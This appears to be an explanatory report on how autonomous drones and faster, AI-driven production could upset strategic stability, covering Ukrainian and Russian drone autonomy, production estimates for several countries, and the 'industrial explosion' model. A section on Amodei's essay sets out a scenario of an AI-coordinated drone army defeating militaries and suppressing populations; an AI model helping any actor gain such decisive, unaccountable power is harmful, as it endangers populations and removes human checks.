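# Strategic stability when one side can mass-produce autonomous weapons faster than another

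## What do strategic stability and autonomous mass production mean?

Strategic stability is a condition in which rival states have little reason to strike first or to race for arms. The idea took shape during the Cold War around nuclear missiles, which the United States and the Soviet Union built over years and could roughly count. By contrast, factories now build the cheapest drones by the million. A drone is an uncrewed vehicle, whether a person or software steers it. Russian and Ukrainian troops launch thousands of drones a day at each other, according to Cyprus Mail's *Ukraine’s defence AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare* (2026).

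A growing share of these drones carry software that does part of the pilot's work. If software comes to do all of it, a state's military strength will depend less on how many soldiers it can train and more on how fast its factories can build drones. Some states can build them far faster than others, which could change how deterrence works, how crises unfold and who wins wars.

### How autonomous are today's drones?

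An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone activates it. Most drones in use do not meet this definition. They differ in whether a person chooses the target and whether a person steers the last stretch of the flight.

| Kind of drone | Who chooses the target | Who steers the final approach |
|---|---|---|
| Remotely flown | Pilot | Pilot |
| With automated terminal guidance | Pilot | Software |
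| Fully autonomous weapon | Software, inside an area that people set | Software |
| Swarm | Operator or software | Software, with the drones dividing the work among themselves |

Pilots still flew most drones in Ukraine as of June 2026, Cyprus Mail reported. The typical one is the FPV ("first-person view") drone, which is small and cheap and which a pilot flies using its onboard camera, often straight into a target. Its weak point is the radio link, which jamming can cut in the last seconds before impact, when the pilot needs it most.

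Automated terminal guidance deals with this by letting software track the target and finish the attack alone. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, interviewed dozens of Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* reports CSIS's findings that hit rates rose from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent and that one Ukrainian company mass-produces a guidance module for $50 to $100. At a 75 percent hit rate, a unit needs fewer than two drones per hit instead of the six or seven it needs at 15 percent, so the same factory output yields about five times as many hits. Some of the people interviewed make the modules, so the top of the range may be overstated, but even half that gain would be large. The political scientist Michael Horowitz calls the outcome "precise mass," meaning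 large numbers of cheap weapons that are each accurate. According to Trench Art, Ukrainian units began using such guidance widely on FPV drones in 2025 and extended it to longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026.

People disagree about whether fully autonomous weapons are already in combat, partly over the facts and partly over what the term means. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* concluded that Ukrainian systems typically did not find, select and engage targets on their own. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* later judged that Russia had "likely" fielded a drone that does. Ukrainian technicians who took apart captured examples of this drone, the V2U, found no equipment for an operator to control it, but did find a computer powerful enough to run target-recognition software.

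In July 2026, a small Russian drone killed three civilians near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia. Investigators told International Business Times that its operators had sent it to the general area and that it then picked its own target, most likely the propane tanks (*Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*). Kryzhanivska (2026) reported in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russian drones with autonomous guidance struck Kyiv on 2 December, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator.

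Ukraine's position is less clear. According to a weapons analyst in Teslova (2026), *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, its forces send Hornet drones by the hundred towards a rough area more than 100 miles away, where software directs the drones onto military targets they find. Officially, Ukraine keeps a human in every decision to attack. A Ukrainian drone developer has described a test in mid-2024 in which ten drones cut their radio links and killed Russian soldiers with no human involved, but Kyiv has not confirmed it, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026).

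Many practitioners deny that full autonomy has arrived. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer with Ukraine's National Guard says current systems have "task-level autonomy", meaning software that tracks, navigates or locks on. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* says it is too early to speak of fully autonomous weapons, but then describes an operator guiding a drone to an area where it searches for and identifies the target on its own. If nobody confirms the strike, that drone meets the definition above. The sceptics seem to have in mind a machine that can run a whole mission and understand what it sees. No such machine is in service, but Russia, and probably Ukraine, are using narrower weapons that recognise a few categories of object inside a chosen area. It is unclear how many of these weapons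 are in service.

A swarm is a group of many drones that coordinate with one another. Journalists and officials often also use the word for many drones that are simply launched together, and Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) criticizes its routine use for large Russian raids with Shahed attack drones. Coordination can be crude. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* describes V2U drones with wings of different colours, each of which watches the drone ahead of it in the order of attack and takes over the target if that drone misses. The article also reports that the Ukrainian company Swarmer's first combat success involved one scout and two bombers under a single operator, and that the company has since tested groups of up to 25. Some Ukrainian analysts expect mature swarms of tens of drones in two or three years, because the radio networks that let drones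 share data become harder to run as the group grows.

*Ukraine relies on AI-controlled swarms of drones* (blue News, 2026) reports that Ukrainian officials said in May that swarms were in the test phase. Russian and Chinese claims go further. *Russian AI-assisted Geran UAV swarms manage to overload Ukrainian air defenses* (TASS) summarises an article in the Russian Defence Ministry's magazine that describes swarms of 20 to 30 Geran drones in operational use. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026) quotes the Chinese state electronics firm CETC as saying that China is moving from demonstrations to systematic deployment. Both the ministry and CETC have an interest in sounding advanced. In late 2026, then, remotely flown drones and drones with terminal guidance exist in large numbers. There are fewer fully autonomous weapons, though how many is uncertain,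 and most true swarms are small.

### What is strategic stability?

The best-known official account of strategic stability is the *Soviet-United States Joint Statement on Future Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Arms* (American Presidency Project), which the two governments adopted at their Washington summit on 1 June 1990 (Conference on Disarmament, *Letter dated 90/06/19*, 1990). They pledged to seek agreements that would "improve survivability, remove incentives for a nuclear first strike" and set a suitable relationship between offensive and defensive arms.

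A counterforce attack targets an enemy's weapons, especially nuclear ones, rather than its cities. Survivability matters because if such an attack could destroy nearly all of those weapons, the side that fired first would win, and both sides would know it. A state has a second-strike capability when enough of its nuclear forces would survive a counterforce attack to retaliate.

The two governments also agreed to reduce the number of warheads on each missile, because missiles with many warheads give an advantage to the side that strikes first. Suppose each side has 100 missiles with ten warheads apiece, and an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying one missile in its silo. The attacker could use 20 missiles, carrying 200 warheads, to destroy 100 missiles carrying 1,000. With one warhead per missile, the attacker would have to use 200 missiles to destroy 100. The same total explosive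 power can therefore encourage or discourage a first strike, depending on how many missiles carry it.

Analysts usually divide strategic stability into crisis stability, which concerns the pressure to strike first during a confrontation, and arms-race stability, which concerns the pressure to build more weapons in peacetime. The 1990 statement uses neither term, but its measures fall under one or the other. Survivable forces and fewer warheads per missile support crisis stability. Under another provision, each side would tell the other at the start of every year how it planned to change its numbers by the year's end. This supports arms-race stability because a government that knows what its rival will have in December has less reason to build against the worst case.

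Failures of stability can lead to pre-emptive or preventive war. A state launches a pre-emptive attack because it thinks the enemy is about to strike. It starts a preventive war because it fears being weaker later, even if the enemy has no plan to attack. Poor crisis stability encourages pre-emption, while preventive war has more to do with long-term trends, including changes in how fast each side builds weapons.

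Applying these ideas to drones takes some care, because the 1990 negotiators dealt with two arsenals of roughly similar size, made up of weapons that inspectors could count and whose numbers changed slowly. A yearly declaration suits such weapons, but it would be much less useful for a weapon that an army can build, fire and replace several times in a year.

### Deterrence and compellence

States try to influence one another with weapons in three main ways, two of which are forms of deterrence, and the same drones can serve all three. Suppose an island state faces invasion by a larger neighbour. If the islanders have so many anti-ship drones that the invasion fleet would probably sink, they are practising deterrence by denial, which discourages an attack by making it likely to fail. If they instead threaten to burn the neighbour's oil refineries in response to an invasion, they are practising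 deterrence by punishment, which relies on the threat of painful retaliation and does nothing to stop the landing itself.

Compellence means using threats or force to make someone do something, rather than refrain from it. The neighbour would be compelling the island if it sent drones against the island's power stations every night until the government agreed to hand over a port. Compellence is generally harder than deterrence, because the target has to give way in public and has reason to expect further demands. A large lead in production might help with any of the three, but not necessarily equally.

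### Why does the rate of production matter?

The weapons a side already holds are its stock, and the rate at which it builds more is its flow. Comparing stocks captures most of the difference in strength between two sides when weapons last decades, but it can make the weaker side look stronger when armies use up thousands of weapons every day.

An invented example shows how. Country A holds 1,000,000 drones and builds 5,000 a day. Country B holds 200,000 and builds 20,000 a day. They go to war and each fires 15,000 a day. After *t* days their stocks are:

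- A: 1,000,000 − 10,000*t*
- B: 200,000 + 5,000*t*

A begins with five times as many drones, yet the stocks are equal after about 53 days. On day 100 A has none left in store and can fire only the 5,000 it builds each day, while B has 700,000 in store. Because both sides fire the same number, the stocks would also be equal on day 53 if there were no war. This calculation leaves out what the drones destroy, including the other side's factories, and A might win in the first seven weeks. But a count of arsenals on the opening day would miss the most important fact about the contest, which is that B builds drones faster.

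A state's rate of production can also change. Surge capacity is how far and how fast a state can raise output once it decides to. Money may be the only obstacle. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, Ukrainian industry could double its output of FPV drones in 2026 if foreign funding arrived. A rival therefore has to estimate what a state could be building in a year, as well as what it holds and builds now.

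Production has not usually been the only limit on armed forces, because weapons need people to operate them. The Straits Times reported that even the smallest drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it. If an army has 5,000 drone crews and each can fly ten missions a day, it can use 50,000 drones a day. If its factories deliver 80,000 a day, the other 30,000 go into storage. Adding crews requires recruits and months of training, and the pool of recruits depends on the population. CSIS found that Russia expects to need a million drone specialists, civilian and military, by 2030. Ukraine has fewer people to draw on and, as *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) describes, increasingly holds its front line with machines. Soldiers can control these machines from outside the trenches, but the machines still need operators.

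Autonomy would loosen this limit. An army must train each new pilot from the beginning, but it can copy targeting software onto another drone at almost no cost. Small Wars Journal warns that such software can spread across units faster than military rules can adapt. The number of drones in action would then depend mainly on factories, parts and the energy to run them.

Parts may be the tightest of these constraints. Each drone needs a computer to run its software, and Kryzhanivska puts the price of a suitable board at around $100, so equipping a million drones would cost about $100 million. Supply can also depend on other countries. Of 705 AI-related components that CSIS identified in Russian drones, more than half came from companies headquartered in the United States, despite sanctions.

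Autonomous weapons still need people to launch and repair drones, choose the areas to search and gather the data that the software learns from. The Hornet's developers trained its software on thousands of hours of battlefield footage. A good targeting program is expensive to develop, and it loses value when the enemy changes its camouflage. Copying the program costs nothing, but every copy has the same flaws as the original.

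### Amodei's claim

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, imagines a swarm of millions or billions of fully automated armed drones, each controlled locally by powerful AI and all coordinated across the world by a still more powerful AI. Such a force "could be an unbeatable army", he writes, able to defeat any military and to suppress dissent by following every citizen around. By powerful AI he means a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a vast number of AI systems as capable as brilliant people, working together. These systems would design better drones, make them harder to jam and speed up their manufacture, so the side ahead in AI would have better drones and produce more of them.

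Amodei doubts that anyone can be sure nuclear weapons would deter a drone conquest. He argues that powerful AI might find missile submarines or disable the satellites that warn of a launch, and that a government might not dare to use nuclear weapons against a drone attack. Other drones might stop the attacking drones, but he thinks only a state with comparable AI could build enough of them at sufficient quality. He also expects a lead in AI to grow, since each generation helps build the next.

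Amodei offers the argument as a hedged warning. "Millions or billions" covers a thousandfold range, and he does not calculate how many drones either task would take. He wrote in January that fully autonomous weapons were coming but had not arrived. The evidence on the V2U and the Zaporizhzhia strike suggests that simple ones have now arrived, though they are a very long way from the force he describes.

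Amodei's sentence combines two claims that need separate tests. The victory claim is that a side with enough autonomous weapons could defeat any armed forces in the world. Whether it could depends on production, losses in battle, defences and nuclear weapons. The control claim is that machines could hold down a population. Amodei's main reason for this claim is that rulers have always needed soldiers and police to carry out their orders, and these people sometimes refuse. In a follow-up essay in June 2026, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argued that a fully automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that trained professionals would be more likely to reject.

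Evidence for one claim can easily be mistaken for evidence for the other. According to The Decoder, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy announced in April 2026 that Ukrainian drones and ground robots had taken a Russian position without infantry, and that the Russians there had surrendered. Soldiers under fire will evidently sometimes surrender to machines. This supports the claim about victory only slightly, because people were probably steering the robots, as they had in a similar operation in 2024. The surrender provides almost no evidence about whether machines could make the residents of a hostile city work, pay taxes and stop hiding fighters.

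Either claim could also hold without the other. Amodei himself describes a world in which several powers have equally strong AI and none can conquer the rest, but each uses it to repress its own people. An army of machines might also destroy every force sent against it and still be unable to govern the country it had conquered.

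## How large are today's production gaps, and could AI widen them?

Ukraine and Russia each build several million small drones a year, and China could probably match either. The United States has so far bought tens of thousands. Nobody publishes audited counts, and many of the figures come from officials who want to reassure allies, alarm them or raise money. The figures are good enough to show a hundredfold gap, but too rough to show whether Ukraine or Russia builds more.

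### Ukraine and Russia

Kateryna Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, estimates that Ukraine's drone output rose from 300,000 in 2023 to 4 million in 2025 and should reach 7 to 8 million in 2026. Voice of America reported her figures from a CSIS discussion on 30 November. Other estimates are higher. In a July speech carried by Interfax-Ukraine's *Zelenskyy*, President Zelenskyy put production at 10 million a year "and there will be 20". Yegor Firsov, a serviceman and former member of parliament, put FPV drones alone at 8 to 9 million in UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026). Bondar's estimate is probably the safest, since she spoke eleven months into the year and does not represent the Ukrainian government.

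Some other Ukrainian figures measure purchases or potential capacity rather than current production. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) reports that the ministry's procurement agency received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 and signed contracts for 5.5 times as many. Those deliveries could grow faster than factory output if the agency took over buying that army units used to do themselves. Udinmwen's *'More than any other country in the world'* (2026) reports Kyiv's claim that it could build more than 30 million drones a year, but this is a figure for surge capacity and assumes that allies would pay.

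Russia planned to build about 7.3 million FPV drones in 2026, along with nearly 7.8 million warheads for drones of various types, according to Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief (Channel 24, *Росія планує виробити понад 7 мільйонів FPV-дронів у 2026 році*, 2026). This is an enemy's account of a plan, so actual output may differ. Syrskyi said in January that Russia and Ukraine were level in drones other than the long-range Shahed type (Trud, *Мащабно производство*), and in May he said Ukraine's lead in FPV drones was growing. If both countries make 7 or 8 million, the difference between them is smaller than the error in the estimates.

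Russia's long-range attack drones, the Geran family modelled on Iran's Shahed, come from a separate and much smaller industry. In August, Ukrainian military intelligence estimated monthly output at about 3,000 jet-powered Gerans and 2,800 of the slower Geran-2, according to LB.ua's *Проблема швидкості комплектуючі з Китаю та підземні цехи* (2026). By October, its estimate was 4,000 jet-powered Gerans and 2,000 Geran-2s, according to UNN's *DIU* (2026). Total output stayed at about 200 a day as the factories shifted from the slower model to the faster ones.

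Other estimates of the same industry differ. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Has 10,000 Attack Drones Stockpiled* cites RBC-Ukraine's figures of 2,000 jet-powered drones a month and a stock of about 10,000 piston-engine drones, whereas military intelligence counts 6,200 Gerans of all kinds in reserve. In January, Syrskyi said Russia was producing 404 Shahed-type drones a day and aimed to reach 1,000. That may have included the cheaper decoys that Russia launches to exhaust air defences. Russia's state order is for more than 100,000 Gerans, decoys and associated reconnaissance drones a year, or about 275 a day.

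These rates fit the pattern of Russian raids. LB.ua reported that Russia launches 150 to 200 drones a day while building up its stock and 600 to 1,000 a day while drawing it down. With 200 new drones arriving each day, a reserve of 6,200 would support raids of 800 a day for about ten days.

### The United States

The Pentagon's main attempt to catch up is Drone Dominance, a programme worth about $1.1 billion that buys small one-way attack drones. Military operators fly the competing drones in four rounds, called Gauntlets, and the best-scoring firms receive the largest orders. "We're starting from basically zero," said Travis Metz, a Pentagon official who helps run the programme, in a Bloomberg feature carried by AviationPros, *US Starts at 'Basically Zero' in Building Cheap Military Drones*. He hopes to buy about 250,000 drones by the end of 2027.

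Officials said they had ordered 30,000 drones after the first round, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Plans Order for 60K More Drones as Drone Dominance Competition Expands*. The programme's tracker later showed 22,320. Roblin (2026) reported in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* that the eleven winning firms had delivered 13,440 of these by 25 August. The schedule called for half the drones within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half.

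Neros Technologies, a California start-up, is the only firm that clearly met the schedule. It delivered all 2,400 of its drones by early July and earned a bonus order for 2,000 more. By 25 August, Griffon Aerospace had finished its 1,920 drones, and Ukrainian Defense Drones, the American arm of a Ukrainian manufacturer, had finished its 2,000, which still awaited inspection. The remaining eight firms had delivered about 45 percent of the 16,000 drones they owed in total, and none had finished by mid-September.

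About 20,000 drones had arrived by the end of November, according to Trent Emeneker, a retired Marine pilot who co-founded a start-up that trains drone crews. Speaking at the same event as Bondar, he said Ukraine would use that many in about a day. He has said elsewhere that the United States would need a million drones a month in a major war (Kommersant's *Bloomberg* (2026)).

In the second round, in September, all eleven designs in the long-distance trials flew 15 kilometres, whereas only 24 percent of first-round entries had managed ten. The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners (Harper, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, 2026). Neros won orders for 14,000 drones, and Perennial Autonomy, founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, won orders for 8,000 (Military Times, *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s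 drone competition*, 2026).

Officials want the price of a drone to fall from $5,000 to about $3,000, but it is still above that target. The Neros order is worth more than $100 million, according to Defense Daily's *Neros Says Gauntlet II Order For Drones And Explosive Payloads*. That comes to over $7,000 for each drone with its explosive charge.

American factories also build drones outside this programme. Teal Drones in Utah, for example, makes 2,000 FPV drones and 1,000 reconnaissance drones a month. Even so, Emeneker thinks all Western countries except Ukraine together build fewer than 500,000 drones a year that contain no Chinese parts.

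### China

Estimates of Chinese output range from a few million drones a year to a billion, largely because they cover different things. The firmest number comes from customs data, which show that China exported more than 2.4 million drones in the first half of 2026, about 25 percent more than a year before, according to yam News' *大陸無人機稱霸全球市場 上半年出口逾240萬架、年增25%* (2026). Estimates of about 2 million a year for the whole country must therefore be too low, unless they exclude civilian drones.

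Emeneker estimates that DJI, the world's largest maker of civilian drones, builds about 20 million a year. DJI does not publish a total, and 20 million looks too high. China exports nearly 5 million drones a year, so DJI would have to sell some 15 million inside China, unless a great many exports are missing from the customs data.

Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, estimated in February that China could quickly raise production to as many as 500,000 small expendable drones a month if it decided to. That estimate is little guide to how many China builds for its armed forces now.

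The largest estimate appears in *The Next China Shock Will Hit Defence*, a guest commentary published by RUSI, a London defence think tank. Andreas Urbanski, formerly of Google and Airbus, repeats a "widely cited" claim that China's civilian factories could produce nearly a billion armed drones a year on command. A billion quadcopters would need four billion motors and a billion warheads. The estimate deserves little weight because the commentary does not explain where it comes from.

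The table converts the more usable estimates to monthly rates.

| Producer | Drones a month | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | About 625,000 | All types, average for 2026 | Bondar, in Voice of America |
| Russia, FPV drones | About 610,000 | Planned output, average for 2026 | Syrskyi, in Channel 24 |
| Russia, long-range drones | About 6,000 | Gerans without decoys, October 2026 | Ukrainian intelligence, in UNN |
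| United States | About 2,300 | Drone Dominance deliveries, March to November 2026 | Emeneker, in Voice of America |
| China, exports | About 400,000 | Drones that crossed the border, first half of 2026 | Customs data, in yam News |
| China, surge | Up to 500,000 | Possible output after a decision to expand | Bloomberg Intelligence, in AviationPros |

### Why unit totals mislead

A small FPV drone and a long-range strike drone each count as one in these totals. The FPV drones in the American trials flew 15 kilometres, so no number of such drones launched from the front line could reach a power station 500 kilometres behind it. A Geran-4 can carry a warhead of at least 50 kilograms up to 850 kilometres, and a Geran-5 can carry 90 kilograms up to 950.

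Comparing drones by cost gives a better sense of proportion than counting them. Russia builds about 72,000 long-range Gerans a year, which is 1 percent of its planned drone total. Trud puts the price of a Shahed-type drone at $20,000 to $70,000, so a year's output of Gerans would cost between $1.4 billion and $5 billion. If a Russian FPV drone costs $500, a figure assumed here for illustration, 7.3 million of them would cost about $3.7 billion, and the Gerans would account for 28 to 58 percent of the total spending.

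Totals for different countries also cover different categories. Bondar's estimate for Ukraine includes every kind of drone, while Firsov's excludes bombers and interceptors. Most of China's drone exports are presumably civilian, from small camera drones to large agricultural sprayers. An army would have to fit them with warheads and probably better radios.

Accuracy matters as much as quantity. According to Airforce Technology, drones that trail a fibre-optic cable to avoid jamming reportedly miss as much as 80 percent of the time. At that miss rate, an army needs five drones per hit on average, compared with fewer than two with good terminal guidance.

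Drones also become less useful as they age. Ukraine's defence ministry approved 1,526 new models of weapons and military equipment in the first eight months of 2026, UA.News reported, and drone software and parts can need updating within weeks. A million drones built a year ago may be much less useful than a million new ones. This is another reason the rate of production matters more than the stockpile, and it makes building a huge stock before a war risky.

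### What sets the rate of production?

An FPV drone is simple to put together. It needs a frame, motors, propellers, a battery, a camera, a radio, some chips and an explosive charge. The part in shortest supply limits output, so a factory with motors for 60,000 drones and batteries for 100,000 can build 60,000.

China dominates the supply of drone batteries, motors and propellers. Urbanski writes that it also makes 90 to 98 percent of the permanent magnets that drone motors need. Soldiers from a Ukrainian brigade took apart a Russian FPV drone and found batteries, motors and a main chip that were at least partly Chinese, according to UNIAN's *Китай катастрофічно випередив США у війні дронів*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Most components of Russia's newer Geran drones are also Chinese. Ukrainian factories buy from the same suppliers, so Beijing has some control over how fast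 both armies can replace their drones.

Federal law bars Chinese components from American military drones, and Roblin blames this rule for the late deliveries in the first round. Firms could not find enough compliant sensors, motors, batteries, chips, speed controllers and navigation systems. The Information reported in *Drone Startups Backed By Eric Schmidt and the Trump Family Win* that, before the second round, most of the competing start-ups failed to produce a drone free of Chinese components and materials.

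Compliant parts also cost more. An American military quadcopter can sell for more than $15,000, at least three times the price of a similar Chinese one. Officials knew about the shortage when they designed the programme, and they hope large, predictable orders will persuade companies to build parts factories. Experts told the Wall Street Journal that building the infrastructure for batteries and motors could take a decade or more.

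China has already used its leverage. In late 2024, it blacklisted the California drone maker Skydio for selling to Taiwan, and the company had to ration batteries. Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, now says the company has effectively ended its direct dependence on China, but he doubts that any firm can be sure about its suppliers' suppliers.

Explosives are a separate constraint. If the average warhead held one kilogram of explosive, Russia's planned 7.8 million would need 7,800 tonnes. Carbon fibre seems to be one limit on Geran production. A planned plant expansion in Tatarstan could let Russia build 28,000 jet-powered drones a year by 2029, on top of about 36,000 now, according to a Politico report that LB.ua cites.

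Procurement rules also affect how quickly countries can produce weapons. Bondar said that before 2022, Ukraine could take up to ten years to get from a military requirement to a finished contract. The fastest purchases now take about ten days, and even a missile takes at most a year and a half. The United States has had more trouble changing its procurement practices. An earlier programme, Replicator, began in August 2023 with the goal of producing several thousand autonomous attack drones in two years, but it produced only several hundred, according to an unnamed person who spoke to Bloomberg. Horowitz, who worked on it at the Pentagon, blamed small budgets and bureaucracy.

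A large order for a single design lowers the price and gives parts makers a reason to invest, but the design may be out of date before the last drone arrives. Drone Dominance holds a new competition about every six months to reduce this risk.

### How Ukraine scaled up

Ukraine had about 3,000 drones when Russia invaded in February 2022, nearly all imported fully built from China, according to Cat Buchatskiy of the Ukrainian military analysis group Snake Island in ChinaTalk's *How Ukraine Scaled to Millions of Drones* (2026). Buchatskiy says volunteers bought DJI camera drones in bulk and brought them to the front for reconnaissance. Soldiers then realized they could strap explosives to cheap drones and fly them into the enemy, and production of first-person-view (FPV) drones began to grow rapidly in the summer of 2023.

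Ukraine had strong reasons to keep building FPV drones because it had less money and fewer soldiers than Russia, and the drones saved both. It also had a large software industry, whose engineers moved into defence work, and a government that encouraged new firms. The country now has about 1,500 arms manufacturers, a third of which make only uncrewed systems. Manufacturers build drones from interchangeable modules, so units near the front can rebuild them and quickly report what works.

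Ukraine now assembles almost all of its drones domestically, but many of the components still come from abroad. More than 40 Ukrainian firms make parts, though Buchatskiy could not say how good the parts are or how many the firms produce. Much of the increase in drone production therefore came from Ukrainian workshops using parts from China's existing industry. A country without access to Chinese parts might increase production much more slowly, even if it copied Ukraine's procurement rules and start-ups.

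Ukraine's output doubled about every six and a half months as it grew from 300,000 to 4 million in two years. Growth from 4 million to between 7 and 8 million means a doubling time of 12 to 15 months. Ukraine's growth has slowed, as one would expect from an industry that has used up the easy gains, but the country doubled its output several times without robot factories or advanced AI.

More complicated weapons take longer to bring into mass production. Russia needed about two and a half years to go from building experimental jet-powered drones to producing 3,000 a month, according to UNITED24 Media's *How Did Russia Go From Testing Jet Drones to Producing 3,000*.

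### The industrial explosion

People did nearly all of this work, and because they are slow to train and limited in number, they limit how fast factories can grow. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, consider what would happen if AI and robots took over the work. If robots can build more robots and the factories they work in, output can grow exponentially. Davidson and Hadshar expect this to begin after an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, because software can be copied in moments while factories take months to build. They warn that if the process is fast, a country ahead in AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive military advantage.

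They describe three stages:

1. **AI-directed human labour.** AI systems watch workers through cameras and microphones, advise them in real time and reorganise whole firms. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that workers would become about twice as productive, that better organisation would triple output and that office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again. Together they round this to a one-time gain of about tenfold.
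2. **Fully autonomous robot factories.** Robots replace the human workers. No single robot copies itself, but a network of factories can make every machine that the network needs.
3. **Nanotechnology.** Very small machines build things at tiny scales. Small objects are faster to make, much as bacteria multiply faster than animals.

The third stage is the most speculative, and a large gap in drone production would not require it.

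Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how long the robot population would take to double for the first time. One starts from American factories, which each year add value equal to about half the value of their buildings and equipment. If they made only more factories and equipment, they would double in about two years. Better management by AI might make this two to four times faster, which brings the estimate to a year or less.

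The other method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock, and twice as well as the average person, would do the work of six people, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this to between one and two years to allow for building new factories, then shorten it to about a year because AI would do the design and management cheaply. They trust this method less than the first.

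Both calculations assume that money can be turned directly into machines. Even when a robot's work has brought in $100,000, enough to buy another robot, building the new one still requires magnets, bearings and chips. American manufacturing figures also leave out the mines and power stations that factories depend on, which would have to grow too. For comparison, the number of robots worldwide most recently took six years to double.

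Learning curves, the fall in a product's cost as producers make more of it, could then make each doubling faster. Davidson and Hadshar reason that if robots become half as expensive to make, the robot population will grow twice as fast. Across the whole economy, costs have halved after about three doublings of production. Most individual industries have taken between one and ten doublings, and Davidson and Hadshar settle on one to five for robots.

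Suppose the number of robots takes a year to double at first, and costs halve after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months and the three after that take nine months. After five years and three months, there are 512 times as many robots as at the start. If costs had stayed the same, there would be about 38 times as many.

If this continued, each set of three doublings would take half as long as the one before, and the number of robots would become infinite after six years. Something must stop this acceleration earlier, but the calculation does not show what or when. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, since fruit flies and rats can multiply at that pace. Their most aggressive extrapolation gives a doubling time of less than a second, which is a good reason not to extend learning curves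 that far.

### What unequal growth would do

Suppose two countries each build 1 million drones a year. Country A doubles its output every year and Country B every two years. If *T* is the doubling time, output after *t* years is 1 million × 2^(*t*/*T*).

| Year | A's output (millions a year) | B's output (millions a year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
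| 2 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 8.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 16.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

A's advantage in stockpiles grows more slowly than its advantage in output. If both sides' output grows smoothly and they store everything they make, A will have built about 21.6 million drones by the end of the fourth year and B about 8.7 million, a ratio of 2.5.

If two countries' output grows at the same rate, a head start keeps the ratio between them constant while the absolute gap grows. Suppose both double output every year but A begins a year earlier. When B builds 1 million drones a year, A builds 2 million. Four years later, B builds 16 million and A builds 32 million, so the difference has grown from 1 million to 16 million. A one-year lead produces a larger ratio when both sides grow faster. If output doubled every three months, a one-year lead would be four doublings, or a ratio of 16. AI could therefore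 widen the gap between two countries even if both had the same technology and one got it first.

Doubling times could also differ because countries choose differently between using robot factories to make weapons and using them to make more robot factories. If a country that could double its industry every year used half its capacity for weapons, its industry would double only every two years. A state that armed early would be stronger at first but might later fall far behind a rival that had invested in growth.

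### Could bottlenecks or imitation close the gap?

Davidson and Hadshar call their paper a "rough research note" and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. In the main text they estimate that the first doubling takes about a year, but they end the supporting appendix by suggesting "a few years". If it takes three years, output will grow about two and a half times in four years, which is slower than Ukraine's wartime growth.

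They acknowledge that if some kind of equipment gets cheaper more slowly than robots do, and nothing can replace it, it could hold back everything else. They guess that raw materials will not be a lasting obstacle, because economies have always found substitutes, used less or mined more. But that record covers whole economies over decades, while an arms race or a war may be over in a few years, and a rival can cut off supplies on purpose.

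A shared bottleneck could erase a lead. In the example above, suppose neither country can get motors for more than 6 million drones a year. A's output reaches that limit after about 2.6 years and stops growing. B's reaches it after about 5.2 years, and from then on the two produce drones at the same rate. But if A makes the motors and B has to buy them, the same bottleneck will make the gap permanent.

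This problem would also limit the first stage of the industrial explosion. If American assembly workers had been ten times as productive in 2026, they would not have produced many more drones, because the firms were waiting for parts. The gain would help more if it extended to the factories that make motors, batteries and magnets, but those factories would also need new machinery and refined metals.

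Imitation is likely to narrow some gaps. Russia adapted an Iranian drone and now builds thousands of its own versions a month. In FPV production, Russia and Ukraine copied each other closely enough to reach similar output. Ukraine licensed its first export of finished combat drones to the US Army in July 2026. Designs and software spread easily in this way, but copying a motor's design does not give a rival the industry needed to make its magnets. Ukrainian firms that want to work in the United States also face rules on citizenship, security clearances and access to test sites.

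AI would not necessarily help the countries that already lead in production. The United States has the leading AI models but a weak drone industry, so better AI might narrow its gap with China. Bondar thinks that Western countries cannot outproduce China and should rely on better software, AI and allies instead. The best Chinese models still trail the best American ones, but only by months. Urbanski goes too far in arguing that China has essentially caught up in AI, partly by training its models on the answers of American ones.

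China's lead in robots is much larger. Urbanski reports that China installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, while the United States installed 32,200 and Germany 26,982. In 2025 Chinese firms sold close to 90 percent of the world's humanoid robots. Parts for a Western robot cost nearly three times as much as those for a Chinese one.

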